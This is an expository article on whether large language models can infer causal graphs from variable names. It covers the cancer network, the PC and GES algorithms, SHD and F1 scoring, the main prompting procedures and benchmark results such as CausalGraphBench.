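# Whether large language models can recover causal graphs from variable names, and how far their answers repeat

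## Causal graphs and how a proposed graph is scored

A causal graph is a diagram of what causes what. Arrows between variables run from each direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. Statisticians call such a diagram a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. People draw causal graphs to work out what an intervention would do, which correlations alone cannot show. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) uses the example of storks. European regions with more storks also have higher birth rates, so a statistical model can predict births from storks quite well, but importing storks would not raise a country's birth rate.

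Researchers have traditionally obtained causal graphs by asking experts or by running statistical algorithms on measurements. Another way is to give a large language model the names of the variables and ask which cause which. Such a model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) defines the task this way, with the variable names as input and the set of arrows as output. It evaluates the output by comparing it with a reference graph, which is a graph already published for the same variables. A reference graph may itself be one expert's opinion or a textbook illustration.

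### The cancer network

One such illustration comes from Korb and Nicholson's textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence*. A patient who is short of breath (the medical word is dyspnoea) visits the doctor, worried about lung cancer. The graph has five variables and four arrows:

- Pollution → Cancer
- Smoker → Cancer
- Cancer → XRay
- Cancer → Dyspnoea

*Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Part 2* (Arora and Hazan, 2016) reproduces the textbook's pages and the graph's probabilities. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, an online collection of benchmark graphs, lists the graph as CANCER.

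Each of the four arrows is a direct edge. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain an edge from X to Y with a hypothetical experiment. If all variables in the graph except X and Y are held fixed, forcing X to vary makes Y vary too, but forcing Y to vary leaves X unchanged.

Smoking also affects breathing in this network, but only indirectly, through cancer. An indirect effect can be small. In the textbook's probabilities, about 3.2% of smokers have cancer, against 0.3% of non-smokers, and cancer raises the chance of breathlessness from 30% to 65%. As a result, 31.1% of smokers are short of breath, against 30.1% of non-smokers. Among people with the same cancer status, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to be short of breath, so the graph has no arrow from Smoker to Dyspnoea.

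Whether an edge is direct depends on which variables are on the list. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models* that if A causes B and B causes C, an arrow from A to C is an error, but it becomes correct once B is removed from the list. The cancer network has this problem. In the textbook's story, the doctor knows that smoking also raises the chance of bronchitis, and that bronchitis causes shortness of breath. Korb and Nicholson left bronchitis out to keep the example small, and they call their graph "just one possible structure for the problem". Somebody who knows about bronchitis and sees only the five names has a good medical reason to draw Smoker → Dyspnoea, but a scorer using the reference graph will mark it wrong.

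A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Cancer is a confounder of XRay and Dyspnoea, so positive X-rays and breathlessness tend to occur in the same patients even though the X-ray does not cause breathlessness. Glymour and colleagues use the term only for unmeasured common causes. Tuberculosis is one in the textbook example, because it can cause both breathlessness and a positive X-ray but is not among the five variables.

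### What an algorithm can recover from data

Data-driven discovery means inferring the graph from measurements, here a table with one row per patient and one column per variable. The PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods, does this by testing for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two does not help predict the other.

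On the cancer network, PC would begin with an undirected line between every pair of variables, ten in all. It would find that Pollution and Smoker are independent without conditioning on any other variable, and remove the line between them. It would then test the remaining pairs conditional on one other variable. Given Cancer, five more pairs are independent: Pollution and XRay, Pollution and Dyspnoea, Smoker and XRay, Smoker and Dyspnoea, and XRay and Dyspnoea. PC would remove those lines too, leaving the four correct ones.

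Next come the arrowheads. Pollution and Smoker each have a line to Cancer and none to each other, and PC separated them without conditioning on Cancer. Only one arrangement fits, with both arrows pointing into Cancer. A variable with two arrows pointing into it like this is a collider, and it leaves a peculiar trace in data, because its causes are unrelated in the population at large and related among people who share the effect. By the textbook's probabilities, 30% of people smoke whatever their exposure to pollution. Among cancer patients, though, 93% of those with low exposure smoke and only 52% of those with high exposure do. (A patient who has cancer without the pollution probably has it for the other reason.)

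The remaining two arrows follow by elimination. If the line between Cancer and XRay pointed towards Cancer, Cancer would also be a collider between Pollution and XRay, which the tests have already ruled out. So the arrow runs Cancer → XRay and, by the same argument, Cancer → Dyspnoea. Glymour and colleagues work through a graph of this shape with one symptom instead of two, for which PC uniquely recovers the true graph.

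Greedy equivalence search (GES) reaches the same result by scoring candidate graphs. Each graph's score measures how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, name the Bayesian information criterion as a popular choice of score. GES starts with no edges and repeatedly makes the addition that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it deletes edges by the same rule. Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that with unlimited data this two-phase search ends at a correct answer.

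These guarantees rest on assumptions:

- Each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once its direct causes are known (the Markov condition).
- The data contain no further independences beyond those the graph implies, such as two paths whose effects happen to cancel (faithfulness).
- No unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.
- The rows are independent draws from one population, and the independence test or score suits the kind of data.

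Tuberculosis violates the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones, because it can cause both an abnormal X-ray and dyspnoea. In real hospital records, XRay and Dyspnoea would probably stay associated even among patients with the same cancer status, and PC would keep an edge between them that the reference graph lacks.

Limited data also causes errors. About 1.2% of people in the cancer network have cancer, so a sample of 1,000 contains roughly a dozen cases, and the tests that place all four edges depend on those cases. Ejaz and Bareinboim report that GES often misses the true answer in samples of realistic size, typically by including too many edges. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 rows from one four-variable graph and compared the scores of possible next steps. In 31% of the datasets, the best-scoring step added a superfluous edge. According to Ni (2026),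 in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, changing the order in which the variables enter PC can change the graph it learns from a finite sample.

### Three graphs that fit the same data

Take Pollution and Dyspnoea off the list, and the network shrinks to a chain. Now three graphs are in play:

- Smoker → Cancer → XRay
- Smoker ← Cancer ← XRay
- Smoker ← Cancer → XRay

All three imply one and the same independence, that of Smoker and XRay given Cancer. The trouble goes deeper than a weak test, as Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed with a line of algebra. Write s, c and x for the values of Smoker, Cancer and XRay. By Bayes' law,

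P(s) · P(c|s) · P(x|c) = P(x) · P(c|x) · P(s|c) = P(c) · P(s|c) · P(x|c)

and the three products are the recipes by which the three graphs generate data, in the order of the list. Any table of frequencies that can come from one of the graphs can therefore come from the other two. A million more patients would change nothing.

A Markov equivalence class is a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. By Verma and Pearl's theorem, two graphs belong to the same class if they have the same lines, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no line between them. GES searches over these classes directly. PC also returns a class, leaving a line undirected if its direction differs between graphs in the class.

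The choice among members can greatly change the predicted effect of an intervention. Ni works out the case where the variables are continuous and every effect is linear, with strength b for the first link of the chain and c for the second. If the chain is right, raising the first variable by one unit raises the last by b times c. Under either of the other two graphs, it has no effect on the last. In the medical version, we cannot tell from the data whether persuading people not to smoke would lead to fewer positive films.

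Anyone who knows what the variable names mean can tell which of the three graphs is right. An X-ray film records a tumour but does not cause it, and people generally start smoking years before they develop lung cancer. These facts rule out two of the graphs without any measurements. The best argument for consulting variable names is that their meanings can supply a direction where conditional independence cannot.

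Ni reviews other methods that orient more edges by assuming more about the data. One of them, LiNGAM, assumes linear effects and random noise that does not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. Under those assumptions, it identifies both arrows of the chain. Another approach assumes that the noise has the same variance in every variable. This also works, but changing the units of one column can make it fail.

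The full cancer network needs no such help. Pollution and Smoker meet at a collider, which fixes the direction of the other arrows, so the equivalence class contains only one graph. Without Pollution, the other four variables would form a class of four graphs, since any one of them could be the root, with every arrow pointing away from it. The full network is therefore a slightly odd showcase for name-based discovery, because an algorithm with enough data could orient every edge without using the variable names, under the assumptions above.

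### Counting the errors

The usual measures treat each ordered pair of variables as a yes-or-no question: does the first directly cause the second? Five variables make 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, and in the cancer network the right answer is yes for four of them. A true positive (TP) is a proposed edge that the reference graph also contains. A false positive (FP) is a proposed edge that it lacks, and a false negative (FN) is a reference edge that the proposal lacks. Then:

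- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of proposed edges that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true edges that the proposal contains
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low

Structural Hamming distance, or SHD, counts repairs instead. *Optimizing Data-driven Causal Discovery Using Knowledge-guided Search* (2023) gives it as

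- SHD = additions + deletions + reversals

where each term is the number of edges somebody would have to add, delete or turn round to make the proposed graph match the reference graph. Lower is better, and zero is a perfect match.

Suppose a model proposes five edges for the cancer network. Pollution → Cancer, Smoker → Cancer and Cancer → Dyspnoea are correct. Smoker → Dyspnoea is not in the network, and XRay → Cancer is reversed. That gives three true positives, two false positives and one false negative, the missing Cancer → XRay edge. Precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67.

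The SHD of this answer is 2 or 3, depending on whether a reversed edge counts as one error or two. The answer needs one deletion and one reversal, which gives 2 if a reversal is a single edit. *Composable Causality* (2026) describes this as the convention. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018) also counts a reversal once for SHD, but treats the reversed edge as a false positive when it computes precision. Babakov and colleagues count a reversal as two errors, a wrong edge to remove and a right one to add, which gives 3. Neither choice is unreasonable, but SHDs from different papers are not directly comparable unless the papers count reversals the same way.

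An SHD of 2 or 3 also needs a baseline, and the natural one is a graph with no edges, which anyone can submit without knowing anything about cancer. Turning this empty graph into the reference graph means adding four edges, so its SHD is 4. The table compares it with the worked answer and two other proposals.

| Proposed graph | Edges | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD (reversal = 1) | SHD (reversal = 2) |
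|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked answer | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| Every direct and indirect effect | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4 | 4 |
| All four edges backwards | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Empty graph | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The graph with every direct and indirect effect has the four correct edges plus arrows from Pollution and from Smoker to each of the two symptoms. Every arrow is true of the network if it means only that one thing causes another, directly or indirectly. The graph's F1 equals that of the worked answer, but its SHD equals that of an empty graph. A model that recognises causes well but doesn't distinguish direct from indirect ones can therefore get a respectable F1 and an SHD no better than if it had proposed no edges.

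Larger graphs have more edges to get wrong, so researchers usually divide SHD by a measure of graph size, but they use different measures. Babakov and colleagues divide by the number of edges in the reference graph, so the empty graph scores exactly 1.0 on every problem and any higher score is worse than proposing no edges. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1) for n variables. On that scale the empty graph scores 4/20 = 0.20 for the cancer network, and its score falls as graphs grow sparser. The smallest version of MUNIN, a medical network listed in bnlearn, has 186 variables and 273 edges. It has 34,410 ordered pairs, so the empty graph scores about 0.008. A score of 0.10 on this network means about 3,400 errors, compared with 273 for the empty graph. Plain accuracy, the share of pairs answered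 correctly, is an even worse guide, because the empty graph is 80% accurate on the cancer network and over 99% accurate on MUNIN.

Comparisons between language models and algorithms also depend on how undirected edges are scored, because PC can leave edges undirected. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* counts an undirected edge as half an edge in each direction. The formal definition of SHD in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) counts each pair of variables whose edge type differs between the two graphs, so an undirected edge in place of an arrow is one full error. Under that definition, PC would score an SHD of 2 on the three-variable chain even if it recovered everything that conditional independence can reveal.

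### What a reader can learn from a name

Someone who reads the variable names XRay and Cancer already knows what kind of thing each one is and roughly which comes first, and may have read about the mechanism. For many pairs of variables, this background knowledge is enough to tell which way an arrow between them would point, if there is one.

It is harder to tell whether two variables are joined by a direct edge. You can't tell from the words Smoker and Dyspnoea that two textbook authors let smoking affect breathing only through a tumour. The reader has to notice Cancer elsewhere in the list, decide whether it accounts for all of the effect or only part of it, and then guess how much the authors were willing to simplify. A reader who gets this wrong may still understand the medicine.

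Variable names also don't show how the variables were measured. If some patients quit smoking on hearing the diagnosis, an arrow from Cancer to Smoker makes sense when Smoker records whether a patient smokes today, but not when it records whether they smoked ten years ago. Korb and Nicholson note that their variables do not separate heavy smokers from light ones and that they assume everyone has at least some exposure to pollution, neither of which is clear from the names. Data are needed to find the strength of an effect, a common cause missing from the list, or a relationship that holds in one hospital's patients and that nobody has written about, because the names don't reveal these either.

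Some variable names carry almost no meaning. Kumar and colleagues classify all 186 names in their version of MUNIN as code-like. Researchers therefore often supply a short description with each name. Babakov and colleagues do so even for the cancer network, and their description of Pollution specifies high pollution where the patient lives.

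## How a language model is asked for causal edges

Using the variables' names and descriptions, a researcher can ask the model about one pair, such as Smoker and Cancer, about everything that Smoker affects, or about the whole graph. The table shows how many queries each procedure takes, counting a prompt (the text sent to the model) and its answer as one query. It leaves out extra queries for breaking ties and repairing contradictions.

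| Procedure | Queries for n variables | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 190 |
| Every triplet | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 1,140 |
| Breadth-first expansion | n + 1 | 21 |
| Whole graph | 1 | 1 |
| Whole graph, then a second pass | 2, or 3 with a step for interpreting the names | 2 or 3 |
| k simulated experts who vote | 2k + 2 | 16 for seven experts |

### Two variables at a time

Pairwise prompting queries the model about each pair of variables in turn, then assembles the answers into a graph. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues first asked a yes-or-no question about whether changing A causes a change in B, then repeated it with A and B swapped. If the model gave the same answer both times, it had not picked a direction, and they gave it half credit, as for a coin toss. In a later version, they merged the two questions into one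 and had the model choose the more likely direction.

Both versions take it for granted that one variable causes the other. To build a graph, the model must also be able to answer that neither does, so Kıcıman and colleagues added a third option. For the cancer network, the prompt would run roughly like this:

> You are assisting a lung specialist. Which is most likely? (A) Changing Smoker changes Dyspnoea. (B) Changing Dyspnoea changes Smoker. (C) Neither causes the other. Reason step by step, then give one letter.

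The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables. Kıcıman and colleagues used a graph of neuropathic pain with 221 variables, which form 24,310 pairs, and tested for the presence of edges on a sample of 100 pairs. The full graph they built from pairs was of Arctic sea ice and had 12 variables.

Recent papers still query the model about pairs of variables. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (2026) describes asking the model once per pair whether the two variables are directly related, and treats an uncertain answer as a "no". *CauTion* (2026) puts up to ten pairs in each query. It asks separately whether an edge exists and which way it points. It asks about direction twice, in opposite framings, and counts the answer only if the two responses agree.

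When a model is asked about each pair of variables separately, its answers can contradict one another. It might answer that poor sleep causes stress, that stress causes drinking, and that drinking causes poor sleep. Each answer is sensible, but together they form a cycle, which a causal graph cannot contain. In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) found more than 10,000 such cycles in GPT-4's pairwise answers for Child, a 20-variable network about heart disease in newborn babies.

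A few wrong answers can create thousands of cycles in a dense graph, so that number is less serious than it sounds. Suppose a model joins all 190 pairs and every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one, except that the last variable points back to the first. This one arrow closes 262,143 cycles, one for each route from the first variable to the last through one or more of the 18 in between. Plain pairwise prompting has no step for removing cycles. *CauTion* adds one, in which the model is shown the uncertain edges in a cycle and flips or removes them.

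Indirect effects cause a different kind of error, in which a correct causal judgment doesn't match the reference graph. A model that picks option A for Smoker and Dyspnoea is right about the indirect effect through Cancer, but the graph has no edge between the two. Adding the word "direct" to the prompt helps only if the model can also see the other variables. The pairwise prompt in Babakov and colleagues' *CausalGraphBench* names only the two variables. Its options describe a change in one variable causing a change in the other, but the model must then report its choice as a "direct causal effect".

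Vashishtha and colleagues worked out what would happen with a perfect expert, someone who knows every causal relationship in the domain but hears about only two variables at a time. This expert would draw an arrow from each variable to everything it affects, so that

- SHD = the sum, over all variables, of (variables it affects directly or indirectly − variables it affects directly)

For the cancer network the sum is 4, and the result is the eight-edge graph from the earlier scoring table. The sum is much larger for Child, a network about heart disease. *From Query Tools to Causal Architects* (Ban, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 edges for Child and 64 cause-and-effect pairs once indirect effects are included. The perfect expert would therefore add 39 false edges and get an SHD of 39, which is worse than the 25 for an empty graph.

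### Three variables at a time

Vashishtha and colleagues proposed asking about triplets instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. List every set of three variables.
2. Have the model draw a small causal graph for each set, without cycles.
3. For each pair, take a majority vote over all the triplets that contain it, and send ties to a stronger model.
4. Merge the results, remove any remaining cycles, and read off the order of the variables.

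A prompt for one triplet might read:

> Here are three variables with their descriptions: Smoker, Cancer, Dyspnoea. Draw the causal graph among them, without cycles, and explain your reasoning. If one of them is unconnected, list it on its own.

Among 20 variables, each pair appears in 18 triplets, one for each possible third member. For n variables the number is n − 2, not n − 1 as the paper states. The third variable gives the model some context, and the ban on cycles rules out some wrong answers. Once the model has drawn Smoker → Cancer and Cancer → Dyspnoea, it can no longer draw Dyspnoea → Smoker. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that this lowers the error rate for a pair, assuming among other things that the two wrong answers are equally likely and that the model never draws a cycle within a triplet.

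However, most indirect effects still appear as edges after the vote. In the cancer network, Smoker and Dyspnoea appear together in three triplets, with Cancer, Pollution or XRay as the third variable. A perfect expert leaves out the edge between them when the third variable is Cancer, but draws it when the third is Pollution or XRay, because neither explains how smoking affects breathing. The false edge therefore wins by two votes to one.

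The merged graph can also contain cycles. A loop through four variables does not fit in a single triplet, so it can form even if the model follows the instruction every time. On Child, GPT-3.5-turbo's merged triplets contained 391 cycles. Vashishtha and colleagues removed the edges with the most divided votes, which eliminated the cycles but left 10 of the 20 variables with no edges.

Asking about triplets of variables takes more queries than asking about pairs, but it can cost less because a cheaper model can answer most of them. For 100 variables, Vashishtha and colleagues estimate $574 for pairwise prompting with GPT-4 and $55 for triplets with GPT-3.5-turbo, using GPT-4 only for ties. They also tried sets of four, of which there are 4,845 for 20 variables, and judged the gain too small to justify the extra queries.

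### Outward from the first causes

Breadth-first search explores a network from its starting points outwards, visiting variables in the order in which it finds them. Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, used it to avoid asking about every pair. Their first prompt shows the model all the variables with descriptions:

> Which of these variables does nothing else on the list affect?

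For the cancer network, the right answer is Pollution and Smoker. Both go into a queue, and the program takes the variable at the front and asks about its effects:

> Nothing on the list affects Pollution or Smoker. So far, Pollution causes Cancer. Which variables does Smoker cause?

Any variable that the model names for the first time joins the back of the queue. If the model answers correctly, it lists Cancer as an effect of Pollution and again as an effect of Smoker, then lists XRay and Dyspnoea as effects of Cancer, and lists no effects for either of those. This takes six queries, compared with ten for asking about every pair. A graph with 20 variables takes one opening query and about 20 expansions, and the 221-variable pain network takes about 222 queries in total. The whole search takes place in one conversation, so the model can refer back to its earlier answers.

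The program drops any proposed edge that would create a cycle. Jiralerspong and colleagues needed this rule because GPT-4 often proposed such edges, even with the current graph in the prompt.

The check rejects any edge that would complete a loop, even if the mistake is in an earlier edge. Suppose the model wrongly lists XRay among the starting variables and then names Cancer as its effect. When later asked about the effects of Cancer, the model may correctly name XRay, but the program will reject that edge because the reverse one is already there. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) describes this commitment to each expansion as the trade-off for using fewer queries. Its own method has the model produce several complete sets of edges and then combines them.

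The search also misses any variable that the model neither lists at the start nor names as an effect of another variable. Such a variable never enters the queue, so the model is never prompted for its effects. Indirect effects can still enter the graph, because the expansion prompt omits the word "directly" from its question about which variables the current one causes.

### The whole graph at once

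Whole-graph prompting needs a single query, however many variables there are:

> You are an expert on lung disease. Here are five variables: Pollution, Smoker, Cancer, XRay, Dyspnoea. List every direct cause-and-effect relationship among them as pairs, with the cause first. The result must contain no cycles.

*CauScientist* (2026) uses a whole-graph prompt that asks the model to work out the direct causes of each variable in turn. A major advantage is that the prompt includes Cancer when the model considers Smoker and Dyspnoea, so "direct" has a definite meaning, although the model still has to use that information. In the *CausalGraphBench* comparison, whole-graph prompts produced better graphs than prompts about pairs or triplets of variables on networks of up to ten variables.

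A model may return a graph with cycles even when the prompt forbids them, so a program has to check the answer. The single-query prompt in *CausalGraphBench* does not forbid cycles. With 20 variables, the model also has to decide on 190 pairs in one answer, and it settles most of them by listing no edge. Babakov and colleagues found that on the largest networks, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 struggled to finish the list of edges before reaching the maximum answer length.

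Ban and colleagues put the whole-graph query in the middle of a sequence of three. First the model explains what each variable means, working from its abbreviation and possible values. Then it lists the direct edges. Finally it receives its own list back:

> Check whether each of these causal statements is correct, and give your reasons: Smoker → Cancer, XRay → Cancer, ...

The version in *CausalGraphBench* asks the model to return only the edges it now considers wrong, with an explanation for each, and then deletes those edges. A second pass like this can remove false edges but can't add missing ones. It can also break a cycle by removing one of its edges, though the prompt doesn't mention cycles.

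Another way to get a second opinion is to simulate several experts. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024), in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, modelled their procedure on the Delphi method, in which human specialists answer the same questions anonymously and then discuss their disagreements. One copy of the model acts as facilitator and writes a set of varied expert profiles, which takes two prompts. Each profile then goes to a fresh copy of the model:

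> You are an epidemiologist with 15 years of experience. Consider these variables. For each pair, does one directly affect the other, and if so, which? Keep to the significant relationships.

A follow-up prompt has the expert list its conclusions. An edge enters the final graph if more than half of the experts propose it. Seven experts need 16 queries, whether there are 5 variables or 50. Unlike human Delphi panellists, the simulated experts never see each other's answers. All of them are the same model with different instructions, so they may well make the same mistakes.

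If an expert says both that A affects B and that B affects A, an extra prompt points out the conflict and has the expert keep the stronger effect. The vote can still produce longer cycles, even from experts who each draw a perfectly good graph. Imagine three of them:

- stress → drinking → poor sleep
- drinking → poor sleep → stress
- poor sleep → stress → drinking

Every arrow here has two of the three votes, so all of them enter the final graph and form a cycle. The 2025 version of the procedure in *CausalGraphBench* adds queries to check for cycles.

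### Asking only for an order

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask for less than a graph. A causal order is a list of the variables in which every cause comes before its effects. Take the chain Smoker → Cancer → XRay, and suppose that a model gets all three pairs right:

- Smoker affects Cancer.
- Cancer affects XRay.
- Smoker affects XRay.

If each answer becomes an edge, the graph has one false arrow, from Smoker to XRay, and an SHD of 1. All three answers are true if they mean only that one variable comes before another, and only the order Smoker, Cancer, XRay fits them. Smoker comes before XRay whether or not Cancer is on the list, so an order does not require separating direct from indirect effects.

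Vashishtha and colleagues score an order by its topological divergence, the number of edges in the reference graph that point backwards in that order. The order above scores 0. The order Smoker, XRay, Cancer would score 1, because the edge from Cancer to XRay would point backwards. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that a perfect expert's pairwise answers always give an order that scores 0, no matter how many false edges those answers add to the graph.

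An analyst can use an order to estimate effects without knowing which edges exist. If there are no unmeasured common causes, the analyst can estimate the effect of Cancer on Dyspnoea by comparing people with and without cancer who match on every variable before Cancer in the order, here Pollution and Smoker.

But an order contains much less information than a graph. Smoker, Cancer, XRay is a correct order for eight different graphs, including the one with no edges. In simulations with six variables, which form 15 pairs, Vashishtha and colleagues found that graphs with a perfect order could have an SHD from 0 to 14. Anyone who wants the edges has to find them another way, usually from data. An order is also more fragile than a graph, because a single cycle means that no order exists. Vashishtha and colleagues designed the triplet procedure largely to reduce the number of cycles.

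Other researchers also require less of the model. Ban and colleagues ask it for direct edges but interpret each one as a claim that some path leads from the first variable to the second. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) puts the weaker claim in the prompt, which tells the model to assume that two variables have a causal link, possibly an indirect one, and to decide which is further upstream. The prompt also suggests considering whether one variable is mainly evidence of an underlying process, a hint that nearly determines the answer for Cancer and XRay. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) covers all the variables in one query, which asks for a list of causal directions that must hold and a list of those that cannot. The model can leave the rest undecided.

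### What else goes into the prompt

Descriptions matter because a name can have several meanings. Kıcıman and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo about ozone concentration and radiation, and it answered that ozone affects radiation. This is true of the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The benchmark's variable was ozone at ground level in a city, which forms in sunlight, so the reference answer was that radiation affects ozone. When the researchers explained this, the model reversed its answer.

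If no descriptions exist, the model may have to guess them from the names, as in the first of Ban and colleagues' three prompts. These guesses can make variables indistinguishable. In a network about growing barley, Babakov and colleagues (2024) found that five different abbreviations were all interpreted as nitrogen content in the soil. For *CausalGraphBench*, they had GPT-4o write the descriptions from the paper that introduced each network. This produces clear names, but a person starting a new study would have no such paper.

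Most prompts also state the subject area and give the model a role, such as an expert on neuropathic pain. *CausalGraphBench* adds the graph's purpose to the prompt. In *CauTion*, the model infers the subject area from the variable names before answering anything else.

Some prompts include worked examples. Vashishtha and colleagues used three, each with a pair of variables, the right answer and an explanation written by GPT-4. Some of their examples came from the cancer network, so they left that network out when testing the prompt. They also tried giving the model its earlier answers as context for the next pair, hoping to avoid cycles. The earlier answers make the prompt long in a large graph, so another version included only edges that touched the two variables being asked about.

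Many prompts include an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Readers can check this reasoning, but the final answer does not always follow from it. In one example from Kıcıman and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo's explanation was that a degenerating disc could be compressing a nerve root, but it then chose the option in which the nerve problem causes the degeneration. When the researchers gave the exchange to GPT-4, it identified the mismatch.

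Finally, the prompt specifies a format so that a program can turn the answer into a graph. Models do not always follow this format. In their 2025 tests, Babakov and colleagues had to repair many answers from the small model Llama 3.1 8B by hand. In the 2024 study, Llama 2, in the role of an epidemiologist, attached most of its edges to a variable called "Urinary tract infection", which was not on the list. Another simulated expert, a medical ethicist, declined to judge medical relationships, and the researchers recorded its answer as a graph with no edges.

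## Tests against published reference graphs

The test that first drew attention to name-based discovery covered only the direction of causation. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI models on the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables in which one causes the other, such as cement and the compressive strength of concrete. From the names alone, GPT-4 picked the right direction for 96% of the pairs, or 97% when pairs from the same source counted for less. The best earlier method, which used measurements of the two variables, had reached 83%. GPT-3.5-turbo got 89%, and the oldest models did no better than chance. GPT-4 also got 98.5% on 67 new pairs that the researchers took from books published after its training data ended.

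### Why direction is easier than existence

Every Tübingen pair has an arrow, so the model only has to decide which way it points. Common sense is often enough for this. For example, the amount of cement in concrete affects its strength, and not the other way round. To build a graph, the model must also recognise the pairs that have no edge, which are usually the great majority.

Kıcıman and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same neuropathic pain graph. When they told GPT-4 that an edge existed, it chose the right direction for 96% of the graph's 475 edges. They then gave it 100 pairs of variables, half with an edge and half without, and added the option that neither variable causes the other. Precision was 0.74, recall 0.58 and F1 0.65.

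GPT-4's F1 of 0.65 is barely higher than the 0.64 that a respondent would get by never answering "neither" and choosing the right direction for 96% of the real edges. That respondent would propose 100 edges, of which 48 would be right. GPT-4 proposed only about 10 false edges but missed 21 real ones. GPT-3.5-turbo scored slightly higher on this test, at 0.68, although it was much worse at directions.

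The sample was also easier than a full graph, because half of its pairs had an edge. Child, the network about heart disease in newborns, has edges for only 25 of its 190 pairs. A model that wrongly joined one in five of the other 165 pairs would add 33 false edges, more than the 25 true ones.

In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) measured separately how many true edges models find and how often they get the direction of those edges right. They used 26 networks with 8 to 70 variables, and for each network they pooled 18 answers from three inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. Half of the prompts gave only variable names and half added descriptions. The pooled answers contained 60% of the true edges, and 96% of those pointed the right way. These models identified direction about as well as GPT-4 had in 2023.

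F1 averaged 0.57 in that study and ranged from 0.84 on Asia, an eight-variable network about lung disease, to 0.25 on a 62-variable network about pneumonia in children. The average SHD was 43.4. An empty graph would average 49.4, the mean number of edges in the 26 reference graphs, so the models' graphs needed only about 12% fewer corrections than an empty graph.

### CausalGraphBench

Kıcıman and colleagues had also used pairwise prompting to build a full graph of Arctic sea ice, with 12 variables and 48 edges. GPT-4 proposed 46 edges and got 29 right. It made 36 errors (17 false edges and 19 missing ones), while an empty graph would have 48. GPT-3.5-turbo proposed 62 edges and made as many errors as the empty graph. But this reference graph is unusually dense, with four edges per variable, and some of its arrows run both ways, so this one test is a poor guide to results on other graphs.

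In 2025, Babakov and colleagues assembled a much broader test for *CausalGraphBench*. They started with 163 published graphs and kept 35. Most of the others were too large to copy reliably from a printed diagram. Of the 35, 14 came from public repositories and 21 from academic papers. These graphs have 5 to 222 variables, with a median of 16 variables and 21 edges.

They compared seven methods. The previous section covered six: whole-graph prompting, the same with a second pass to remove edges, pairs, triplets, breadth-first expansion and simulated experts (three in this case). The seventh was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. For each graph, they trained a separate copy of the model on the other graphs in the benchmark, then gave it a whole-graph prompt.

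Babakov and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Asking about variables in pairs or triplets takes so many queries that they tried it only on the ten graphs with up to 10 variables. They limited breadth-first expansion to graphs with up to 50 variables.

The table gives GPT-4o's results. Each figure is an error count divided by the number of edges in the reference graph, averaged over graphs.

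| Method | False edges (up to 10 variables) | Missing edges (up to 10) | SHD (up to 10) | SHD (up to 50) | SHD (all graphs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Whole graph, second pass | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned, whole graph | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Three simulated experts | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Breadth-first | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 1.66 | not tested |
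| Pairs | 1.49 | 0.18 | 1.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Triplets | 2.04 | 0.10 | 2.02 | not tested | not tested |
| Empty graph | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A missing-edge figure of 0.39 means that the model found 61% of the true edges, and a false-edge figure of 0.26 means that it added about one wrong edge for every four in the reference graph. A reversed edge counts as both missing and false. SHD is the sum of the two figures, apart from small discrepancies in the published numbers.

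Written with the true and false positives of the earlier scoring example, and E for the number of edges in the reference graph, the score is

- SHD / E = 1 − TP / E + FP / E

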